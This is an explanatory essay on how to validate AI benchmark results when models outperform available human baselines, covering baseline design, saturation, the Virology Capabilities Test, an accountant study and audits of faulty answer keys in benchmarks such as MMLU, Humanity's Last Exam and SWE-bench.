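# Validating evaluations of AI models that outperform the available human baselines

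## What human baselines do in an evaluation and what is lost without them

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, a grader decides whether each response is right, and the results add up to a score. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. The grader often uses an answer key, which lists the answers the test treats as correct. The key can differ from the ground truth (the answer that is really correct, or the outcome that occurs) because the people who compile keys make mistakes. A benchmark is an evaluation that many groups run in the same form.

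*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, to distinguish the phenomenon of interest (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task (answering the word problems) and the metric (whether an answer matches the key exactly). A claim, for instance that a model reasons well, builds on all three.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with subjects from genetics to international law, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Random guessing yields 25%, which sets the bottom of the scale, but whether 90% is impressive depends on what people score. Evaluators therefore often give people the same tasks. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group under stated conditions.

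All this assumes access to someone who knows the subject better than the model does, which many developers no longer have. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, compares them to a student who has to evaluate the teacher's solution.

### The four jobs people do

People supply the correct answers, show how hard the tasks are, grade responses, and provide a reference point for interpreting the score. The same experts often do several of these jobs at once, which makes it easy to miss that one can fail when the others don't.

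People usually supply the answers before the model is evaluated. In Huyen's example of fraud detection, analysts label a set of transactions as fraudulent or legitimate, and the developer compares the model's predictions with those labels. Because the labels only record the analysts' judgments, a model that catches a fraud they missed is marked wrong.

Evaluators measure how difficult a task is by recording how many people succeed at it or how long they need. METR, a research organisation, hired programmers and timed them on the software tasks it sets to models, and it bases its "time horizon" estimates on those times. Without a measure like this, scores from different tests have no common scale. Lee points out that everyone agrees the newer benchmark Humanity's Last Exam is harder than MMLU, but nobody can easily say how much harder.

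Human grading matters where no answer key can list every acceptable response, as with essays, summaries or research plans. When Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching and only 13.0% on human ratings. In most published benchmarks, then, expert judgment enters through the answer key, and any errors in the key remain until someone checks it.

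Finally, a human baseline lets evaluators translate a score into a statement such as "as good as a virologist". Only 32.4% of the 445 benchmarks came with a comparison to a human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers who have a baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It asks developers without one to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgments. Comparison with an earlier model's score shows progress, but a hospital or regulator cannot use it to determine what the new model can be trusted to do.

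Even a careful human baseline does not establish construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues define it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. Their example is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how a language model handles large numbers. The inference is safer for a human contestant because teachers have long experience of which skills go together in people, but not in models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores sharply.

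"As good as a virologist" therefore contains two claims: that the model matched virologists on the test, and that the test measures skill in virology. A human baseline supports only the first claim. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in the review offered any evidence of construct validity, and beating people by a wider margin does not supply that evidence.

### What "superhuman" can mean

Kearns notes that on many benchmarks, a "superhuman" model is one that exceeds average human accuracy. This is the weakest of four situations that people call "superhuman", and each situation leaves an evaluator in a very different position.

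A model may simply outperform the people tested. Models did so on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, within eighteen months of its publication in 2019 (Esposito and Zhang, 2026, *The Benchmark Ceiling*). Nothing is permanently lost in this case, because more capable or more careful people could still take the test, correct the answer key and grade the responses. The practical question is whether the baseline group was good enough to begin with.

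The model may beat the best people alive, as chess programs have for decades. No grandmaster can now supply the correct move in every position, and "plays like a world champion" understates how well the programs play. But the winner is clear from the rules, without a grandmaster's judgment. Huyen makes the related point that the outcome of a chess game is easier to evaluate than the strength of one move.

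In other cases no person can do the task, but people can check the result. In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. He published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year), and that Claude's role was to help adapt existing factoring software. The task is beyond people only in the sense that no one could do it with pencil and paper. Teams with large computers had already factored smaller numbers of the same kind.

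Finally, a model may produce results that no person can check. Suppose it writes a 50-page informal proof in a field where no available mathematician can follow the whole argument. The evaluator cannot tell whether the model solved the problem, and cannot score the model on a set of a hundred such problems.

These situations all differ from saturation, in which scores are so near a test's maximum that the test no longer separates models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) stress in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that two models can both exceed the human baseline and still differ clearly from each other. The maximum can also be below 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so legitimate scores stop near 93%. Lee reports that frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range narrow enough that noise could explain the differences.

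Akhtar and colleagues measure the loss of separation with a saturation index, S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model divided by the standard error of that gap. S approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. In calculating the standard error, the index replaces the number of test items with its square root so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. If the two models score 92% and 90% on a test of 10,000 items, the formula therefore uses 100 items. The standard error is then about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.5, and S is about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 items in the formula, the standard error would be 0.4 points and S would be practically zero.

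By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on the use of the square root of test size. When Akhtar and colleagues used full test sizes instead, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation class, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count. Saturation can also be good news, because if a test has construct validity and a sound answer key, models clustered at the top have mastered the task.

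### Why checking can be easier than solving

Factoring shows plainly how an evaluator can verify work that no person could have produced. To find the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand, a solver divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until reaching 89, the twenty-fourth prime. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97, because the checker only has to test the candidate the solver found.

The gap between the work of finding a factor and the work of checking it grows enormously with the size of the number. RSA-260 has 260 digits and a prime factor of 130 digits, and there are more than 10^127 primes of up to that length. The best methods avoid trying every prime but are still slow. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that the team that factored the smaller RSA-250 in 2020 needed several months and tens of thousands of computers.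 When the engineer Eric Lu posted a factor of RSA-260 in September 2026, one division was enough to confirm it. Lu said almost nothing about the method beyond a probable joke about "good old paper and pencil", but an evaluator who can verify a result doesn't need to trust the solver or understand how the solver found it.

Many tasks have results that are harder to check. Huyen observes that to judge whether a coherent summary of a book is accurate, the grader may have to read the book, which is most of the work of writing the summary. In other tasks, only part of the result is easy to check. Anyone can add up the length of a model's proposed delivery route, but confirming that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the best one. Much professional work has no agreed result to check against. Lee notes that people may disagree about whether a project was done well, even when humans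 did the work.

Proofs and computer programs fall in between. There may be no one available who can check a 50-page proof from start to finish, but people can often tell whether line 12 follows from line 11 once someone points to it. A witness is a specific, checkable piece of evidence that an answer is wrong, such as a counterexample or a failing test case. One valid witness is enough to show that an answer is wrong, but if critics find none, either the answer is correct or the critics were not good enough. Matters of taste often have no witnesses, and neither do some claims that a thing exists when the argument doesn't construct an example.

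### Four ways ordinary benchmarking fails

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, list four conditions that undermine the usual practice of writing questions, setting an answer key and grading against it. They call it the "post-comprehension regime" when at least one of these conditions holds and ordinary benchmarks can no longer measure significant improvement.

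People may become unable to write frontier questions reliably. Evaluators would then lose the tasks themselves and have fewer correct answers, since whoever writes a hard question normally writes its solution. A useful question has to be too hard for current models, have a well-defined answer and take a reasonable amount of effort to write. Research mathematicians reportedly took months to produce the few hundred problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Marro and colleagues argue that making questions longer does not solve the problem, because length tends to add ambiguity faster than it adds real difficulty.

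Replacing evaluation questions may become expensive long before it becomes impossible. In the model that Esposito and Zhang propose, a question's power to separate AI models is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best AI models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. The function φ peaks where difficulty equals capability, so useful questions have to become harder as AI models improve. Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. This is plausible where few experts can write such questions, but the conclusion that replacement costs will accelerate follows directly from this assumption.

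A different problem arises when people cannot verify the answer key. They can then no longer supply the correct answers, and a reference answer from another model does not help, because nobody can confirm that answer either. People may also be unable to grade whole answers. These two problems often occur together, but they affect different tests. A question with a short numerical answer needs a correct key and hardly any judgment from the grader, whereas a proof or a research plan has no short key, so grading it depends on someone being able to assess the whole.

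Marro and colleagues expect software to relieve both problems only partly. In formal verification, a program checks every step of a proof written in a precise language. Their strongest point about this method is that the program cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the evaluator meant. They also argue that if a model writes the formal proof, the evaluator has to trust the model instead. This is much less convincing, because the checking program applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. The evaluator has to trust the checker and the statement, but not the model.

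The last condition is that people cannot tell a hard question from an ill-posed one, so a human baseline can no longer show how difficult a question is. A question that every model fails may need a new idea, lack a necessary assumption, presuppose knowledge the labeller does not have, or have no solution. Telling these apart usually requires solving the question or coming close, which the labeller cannot do.

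A human baseline gives a model's score meaning, and in practice this can be the first function it loses. Once a model passes the best human score, the baseline can show that the model is better than people but not how much better, even if the questions, answer key and grading are all sound. This happened in chess, where engines surpassed the best human players but the rules still determine who wins each game.

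How close any field is to the other failures is still disputed. Marro and colleagues concede that they cannot study superhuman evaluation directly. In their trial, models attacked one another's mathematical answers and people ruled on disputed errors, so adjudicators with master's degrees or doctorates were still able to settle what the automated judges could not. The conditions can also arise separately. Someone evaluating factoring programs can quickly make a new question with a known answer by multiplying two primes, even when the product is too large for any person to factor. An evaluator of book summaries may run out of people willing to read the books, even though every book is still well within human understanding.

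## Checking whether a model has really passed the human baseline

A claim that a model has passed the human baseline depends on both the model's score and the human score, and the human score is usually less reliable. An evaluator can run a model on every question ten times overnight, but experts are slow, expensive and hard to recruit.

Early claims of superhuman performance on language tests had this weakness. Microsoft's DeBERTa model took the lead on SuperGLUE with an average score of 90.3, against 89.8 for people (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021). *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores had come from on SuperGLUE and on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. It found so many differences between the conditions for people and for models that the scores could not show which of them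 performed better.

### The people and their working conditions

A human baseline describes only the people who took part, so they have to suit the claim being made about the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a claim about general human ability, but it would set a very low bar for a claim about virology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that some developers describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert the people were. If participants know less than their description suggests, the baseline is too low and the model looks better than it is.

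Recruitment can skew a baseline even if every participant is qualified. Fifteen virologists from one laboratory share methods and gaps in knowledge, so they may do unusually well or badly, depending on the questions.

Specialty matters as much as qualifications, because a chemist with a doctorate may know little about cell biology. If evaluators assign questions at random, they count wrong answers caused by such gaps as expert errors, which again lowers the baseline. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, avoided this by matching participants' expertise to each question's subfield. About three quarters of the participants held doctorates.

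The participants also need enough time and suitable tools. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, took unusual care over this. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature before starting. People and models had the same computing budget and the same time, and the same AI coding agent carried out the experiments for both, so that slow programmers were not at a disadvantage. The participants could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Evaluators need to enforce a rule like this, because if people secretly use a model, the baseline partly measures that model's ability, tends to be too high and may hide a real lead over humans.

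Pay affects how hard people try. For ReCoRD, one of SuperGLUE's reading tasks, crowd workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On MultiRC, another reading task, people got 18.2% of true-or-false judgments wrong, and their pay is unknown. For the first version of SQuAD, its makers advised workers to complete five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues plausibly suspect that poor pay lowered some of these scores, but only a comparison with better-paid workers could show it.

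### The average, the best person and the team

The same group of people can yield very different baselines, depending on how their answers are scored. Suppose five people each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 70%, but their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. A model that scores 78% would therefore pass a baseline based on the average score but not one based on the majority vote.

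For most tasks, SuperGLUE took a majority vote, usually of five workers, as the human answer, but it averaged individual scores on one task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. People still scored higher on that task, 80.0 to 77.7. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every participant's answers so that others can recalculate the baseline with whichever method suits their claim.

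How much stricter "better than the best human" is than "better than average" depends on how many people tried. If scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two people will on average score 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 57 about 2.3 above it. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each task, with at least two experts per task. This is fairer than an average for open-ended research, where a few people are much better than the rest, but the best of two or three recruits may still be far below the best in the field.

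The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has a much larger comparison group for one of its tests. Since 2018 it has asked 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology to predict how well RNA sequences will perform and to design better ones. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compares the model with the 75th percentile of this group and with the top participant. On prediction, the model exceeded the 90th-percentile human score, and one of its eight attempts beat the top participant. Anthropic concludes that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers". The evidence supports this if "top" means roughly the top tenth, but one winning attempt out of eight does not show that the model usually beats the best participant.

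### Instructions, attempts and margins of error

Evaluators can also unintentionally give people and models different tests. On six SuperGLUE tasks, people answered 100 randomly chosen questions each, while models answered the full test set. People also practised on 30 examples per task, whereas the leading models had been trained specifically for these tests, which gave the models an advantage.

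A study's design can also inflate the human baseline. *SciPredict* had its participants answer each question once, then again after reading background material, to mirror the conditions for models. The participants had already thought about each question before the second round, which could have raised their scores in that round.

The number of attempts matters most when evaluators report only the best one. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five tries. If each person had one try, the fair comparison is with the model's average. In the RNA test, Anthropic kept the main conditions similar for models and people. Models had a two-hour budget for using tools, and the human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Anthropic also ran a version in which models had 24 hours and could study eight graded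 attempts by an earlier model. It left the human baseline out of those results because the people had seen no earlier attempts.

The margin of error is the last thing to check, because statistics can't correct for a badly chosen group of people. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions. The standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 83% to 95%. The five best models scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, all inside that interval. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because another group of workers would have answered the same questions differently.

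Evaluators can plan for this second kind of uncertainty with a power calculation, which estimates how many participants a comparison needs. Wei and colleagues recommend one in their 2025 work on human baselines, which *STREAM* cites. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 16 experts give an average accurate to within 10 points, and about 62 give one accurate to within 5. A small group can make the baseline too high or too low, but developers are more likely to announce a win than a loss, so the published errors will tend to favor models.

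### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the most widely used comparisons between models and working scientists. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed it to measure laboratory troubleshooting, which depends on practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

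To build the test described in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team recruited 68 virologists by email and at a scientific conference. It required at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. The virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322, of which 221 contain an image.

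For the baseline, expert virologists answered only questions in areas where they had declared expertise, and they could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in 2025, scored 43.8%. These two figures, which people often quote together, are not strictly comparable, because o3 answered the whole test while each expert answered a selection. SecureBio made a sounder comparison using only the questions each expert answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the test existed, also beat the median expert.

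Specialists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own field, which is surprisingly low. The questions are certainly hard, which is one of several possible reasons. The team removed those that a web search could answer, and contributors drew on problems that people tend to fail to solve without an experienced colleague to ask. If difficulty explains the low score, the comparison with models is sound.

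The experts' actual specialties may also be narrower than the ones they declare. Someone who lists cell culture as a strength may have spent years on one variant of a technique and never used the variant in the question. In that case, the baseline measures the performance of capable virologists working slightly outside their daily routine. A model trained on a broad literature has a real and useful advantage there, but it might not beat someone who uses that exact method every week.

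Strict scoring probably accounts for much of the experts' low score. In the multiple-response format that SecureBio uses, an answer counts only if it selects every correct option. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The expert will get all five right on only 0.74⁵, or 22%, of questions. Under the same assumptions, o3's 43.8% corresponds to judging about 85% of statements correctly. Strict scoring can therefore turn a moderate difference in knowledge into a twofold difference in score, though it doesn't change who is ahead.

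The most serious possibility is that the answer key contains errors. Each answer in VCT records the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio noticed several questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key. When the key is wrong, experts who know the right answer lose points. A model may lose fewer if it has learned the conventional view from the same literature that shaped the consensus. The possibility of such errors limits the claim that models have passed the human baseline. SecureBio interprets its results as showing that models are better than individual experts at identifying the expert consensus.

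That claim is well supported, but it doesn't establish how models compare with a group of experts, and virologists do work in groups. The virologist who wrote the SecureBio post describes taking failed experiments to several colleagues during a doctorate and asking each for advice. Comparing models with the majority vote of five specialists on each VCT question would show whether a model can replace that kind of consultation in addition to a single expert's opinion.

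Later models have moved further ahead. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% a few months later, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In June Anthropic reported 56% for Claude Mythos 5, and has since reported 58% for Mythos 5.1.

Differences of a few points between these models mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. The models' lead over the expert average is about ten times as large as these shifts. SecureBio's 0.3-point margin of error for GPT-5.5 is too small to include the uncertainty from having only 322 questions, which could be as much as 5 points either way.

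Many experts answer only part of a test, which also complicates comparisons between a model and individual experts. On another SecureBio benchmark, which tests rare biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. An expert who answers very few questions can score very high by luck, which makes it harder for a model to beat every expert. A model that beats every expert on VCT has therefore passed a fairly demanding test, provided the answer key is correct.

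### The accountant study

A more recent and much smaller study found an even larger gap. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reports that the company Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants to complete four realistic scenarios of closing a company's books at the end of a month. Each scenario required them to find the right numbers in working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and several other recent models scored at or near 100%. The best models in early 2025 scored below the accountants' average.

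Even the best accountant scored lower than the leading models, so the margin of error is not a concern here. The main weakness is the choice of tasks, which were simplified from a Mercor benchmark whose writers had tried to make models fail. The writers added realistic details that were easy to miss, and overlooking one number could spoil much of the result. But once models became reliable at reading every file, those who missed these details were mainly people working alone, without colleagues or any knowledge of the company.

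The task writers had predicted scores of 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. Barton calls the participants junior accountants, but they had an average of five and a half years of experience. They scored 37%, above the prediction for juniors and well below the one for mid-level staff, so whether they seem to have done well depends on whether they are labelled junior or mid-level.

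Four tasks are also a narrow basis for a claim about accounting. Twenty perfect attempts show that Opus 5 is reliable on these four, but more attempts at the same tasks don't measure how well it does on other tasks. Even if the four were a random sample of similar work, a model with a true success rate of only 47% would complete all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Barton limits the claim to well-defined tasks of medium length and notes that the study left out work such as talking to clients.

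Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the labor of experts who build and grade tasks for AI developers. Barton argues that benchmarks should move towards work that people cannot do or cannot afford to do, which would be good for Mercor's business, and mentions that some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build. Mercor's interest is no reason to doubt the scores, but other researchers should repeat the study with their own tasks before anyone applies its results to the whole profession.

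VCT has far more questions than the accountant study and a better match between people and tasks, and there is no sign that its questions were designed around models' weaknesses. The accountant study has one advantage: its answer key depends less on professional opinion, because an accounting table has a definite right answer.

### What a report should disclose

*STREAM*'s reporting requirements include most of these checks. Reviewers give a developer's report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point if it meets only the minimum. For a human baseline, the minimum is the basic facts about the participants, their results and their working conditions. For full credit, the developer must also report a margin of error, any feature of the recruitment likely to bias the sample, and any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test, and explain what motivated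 participants and how long they actually spent on a typical question.

All of this has to appear in the developer's own report, even when another organisation collected the baseline. A developer that reported only that experts averaged 22.1% on VCT would not meet even the minimum. But *STREAM* covers only disclosure, so a report can earn full marks for openly describing a poor baseline. In the dangerous-capability tests it applies to, a baseline that is too low leads readers to overestimate a model's risk.

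A developer who leaves out a human baseline has to support the reason with details. If the reason is cost, an estimate of the cost is enough. Another acceptable reason is that a baseline would be uninformative, because the tasks are trivial for people or because weaker models have already scored far above experts.

For full credit, the developer must also explain why its substitute for the baseline is valid and state the main uncertainties. *STREAM* warns that comparing each model only with other models creates a "ratcheting" effect, in which every release looks like a small step while absolute ability becomes dangerous.

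After recent models passed the highest human scores on many of its tests of AI research skills, Anthropic did not run those tests for Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on how the model performed in its own researchers' daily work. On VCT, Anthropic still treats the expert average of 22.1% as the threshold for notable capability. Models have scored above that level for more than two years, so the threshold can no longer distinguish one new model from another.

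The exemption for models far above experts lets a developer skip a new baseline because an older model beat the experts, but any fault in the original comparison then carries over to every later claim. The developer should therefore check the original expert group, test conditions and scoring before deciding that a new human baseline would add nothing.

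## Finding errors in the answer key

Answer keys for hard tests nearly always contain some errors, and how much these distort the results depends on how well the models perform. Suppose 6% of a test's recorded answers are wrong. Model A answers 98% of all questions correctly, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the test. It earns a point only when both it and the key are right, so it scores 0.94 × 0.98, or about 92.1%. Model B answers 95% of the correctly keyed questions correctly, which contributes 89.3 percentage points to its score. On half of the remaining questions it gives the same wrong answer as the key, perhaps because it and the key's writers learned a common mistake from the same textbooks, and this adds 3 points. B scores 92.3% and ranks first, although its true accuracy is at most 92.3% and A's is 98%.

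Answer-key errors on 6% of questions can shift the gap between two models by at most 12 points, if the better model loses 6 points and the worse one gains 6. A model that is really 30 points ahead therefore stays ahead. Near the top of the scale, where models differ by two or three points, these errors can change which model ranks higher.

Key errors also account for a larger share of apparent failures in a strong model than in a weak one. Model A is marked wrong on 7.9% of the questions, but about three quarters of those answers are correct. For a model that is right half the time and never gives the same wrong answer as the key, only about 6% of the answers marked wrong are correct. A developer who studied model A's apparent failures to learn its weaknesses would mostly be looking at errors in the key.

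This test has a noise ceiling of 94%, the score a perfect answerer would get. A model that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong answers in the key, which is a reason to suspect that it has seen the key.

### What audits have found

The roughly 6.5% error rate that people quote for MMLU comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). Annotators labelled a subset of the questions by hand, recorded the type of each error, and looked for the question's original source to confirm the error. Using these labels to correct the rest of the test automatically proved difficult.

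Harder tests have turned out to have worse answer keys, partly because of how their makers select questions. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) describe how the organizers selected them in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They gave each proposed question to several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined these, and the organizers approved the final set.

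Discarding questions that models answer correctly removes good questions faster than bad ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the other 950. Only 190 sound questions survive, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21% before any reviewer sees a question. The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam could do little about this, since they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

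FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed the problem when it tested its own agent on the exam. It combined human review with AI analysis and concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that were wrong or misleading in light of published research. It then released a smaller, vetted set called Bio/Chem Gold. According to an update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, Scale AI's own check found a rate of 18%. The difference may be partly because FutureHouse counted misleading answers. Even 18% is nearly three times the error rate for MMLU.

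In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, several models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the results. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Where a fault looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a final group chose between or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

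Some revisions changed only the explanation, which isn't scored, so these counts do not mean that most of the exam's answers were wrong. Correcting the exam raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 points overall and by 38 points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed. Those questions must therefore make up about a quarter of the text-only exam, which is close to what the chemistry and biology audits found.

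On that quarter, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and from third place to first among seven models. On the full exam, where the original scores ranged from 20% to 40%, no model overtook another. Alibaba, which ran the audit, also develops Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the models scored. The models' gains ranged from 7.8 to 11.5 points, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2, so there is no sign that the corrections favored it.

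In coding evaluations, the key is usually a set of hidden tests that the model's program has to pass. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, came out of a 2024 review in which three engineers examined each of 1,699 candidates, but many flawed tasks remained. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve, and 59.4% of them were flawed. In one example, the task described one bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

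The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set. There may be more among the 362 tasks outside the audit.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, some task descriptions omitted requirements or were misleading, and some tests checked too little. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

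The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes probably came from tests that checked too little.

Expert-written problems in research mathematics have also contained errors. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June after human review. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version fixed 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original set.

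### How to run an audit

In the usual procedure, the evaluator gives the test to several strong models and collects the questions on which their answers differ from the key. Each challenge to the key must come with evidence, such as a derivation, a published source or a failing test case. A person who knows the subject compares that evidence with the case for the existing answer and decides whether the key is wrong. The evaluator then publishes a new numbered version of the test, lists the changes and rescores every model, because scores from different versions are not comparable.

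In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. Their benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, uses sentences from long AI-written research reports, and its answer key records whether the scientific literature supports each one. Checking a single sentence can take hours. The researchers call their procedure audit-then-score because the key is corrected before the model is scored.

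The researchers first tested the experts, who were doctoral students labelling claims from reports. The reports were on questions the students had posed, in fields where they had published as first author. Among the 621 claims in the main test set, the researchers hid 143 whose answers they already knew. They had made 120 of these by inserting an error into a real sentence, for instance by swapping the findings of two papers. The other 23 were narrow statements that the researchers had checked against the cited source.

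The experts labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, which shows how easily specialists miss a subtle mistake in a long report on their own subject. Their error rate of about 40% does not apply to an ordinary answer key, because most of the hidden claims contained an inserted error. Marking every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. Among the claims in the test set without an inserted error, only 27% were unsupported.

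Three audit rounds followed, in which progressively stronger AI agents challenged the answer key. Where an agent disagreed with the current key, it submitted a verdict with reasons, and the expert decided whether the agent's evidence was better. The experts knew that both sides could be wrong, but they weren't told how accurate each agent was. The key's accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit and 90.9% after the third.

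Based on the published percentages, expert and agent disagreed on 63 of the 143 hidden claims in the first round. The experts accepted 32 of the agent's 40 valid corrections and rejected 19 of its 23 mistaken ones, so they ruled correctly 81% of the time. Comparing two sets of evidence was evidently easier for them than finding evidence on their own. No comparison group of experts rechecked their labels without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

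The whole benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours. On the main test set, the first labelling used about two thirds of the experts' time, and the three audits used the rest. The number of claims needing an expert's attention fell from 361 in the first audit to 182 in the third. Huang and colleagues calculated that settling a random three quarters of the disputes in each round would have brought the key to 89.5%, and settling one quarter to only 76.2%.

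They attach each result to a numbered version of the key, so that others can rescore old answers against a newer version. They plan to let AI agents settle most future disputes, and to bring experts back whenever more than 5% of the verdicts change. Agents in both roles could gradually bias the key towards their own ways of searching and reasoning. The hidden claims provide a check on this, because their answers do not depend on agents' judgments.

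### What a review of disagreements misses

An audit that starts from disagreements between the model and the answer key cannot find errors that the two share. In the first DeepFact audit, the expert and the agent were both wrong about 16 of the hidden claims. The audit corrected none of these errors, which made up more than half of the 28 that remained. Later agents exposed at least a few of the shared errors by disagreeing with the key where the first agent had agreed.

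Reviewing only one model's disagreements with the key also favors that model. Suppose the test that Models A and B took has 1,000 questions, 60 of them with wrong keys. If the evaluator reviews only B's disagreements, the review finds 30 of the wrong keys. If B answered all 30 correctly, its score rises to 95.3% and A's to 95.1%. B still ranks first because it keeps its points for the 30 errors it shares with the key. Reviewing A's disagreements would expose all 60 wrong keys, giving A 98% and B at most 92.3%. The evaluator doesn't know beforehand which model shares more of the key's errors, and should therefore pool disagreements from models by several developers.

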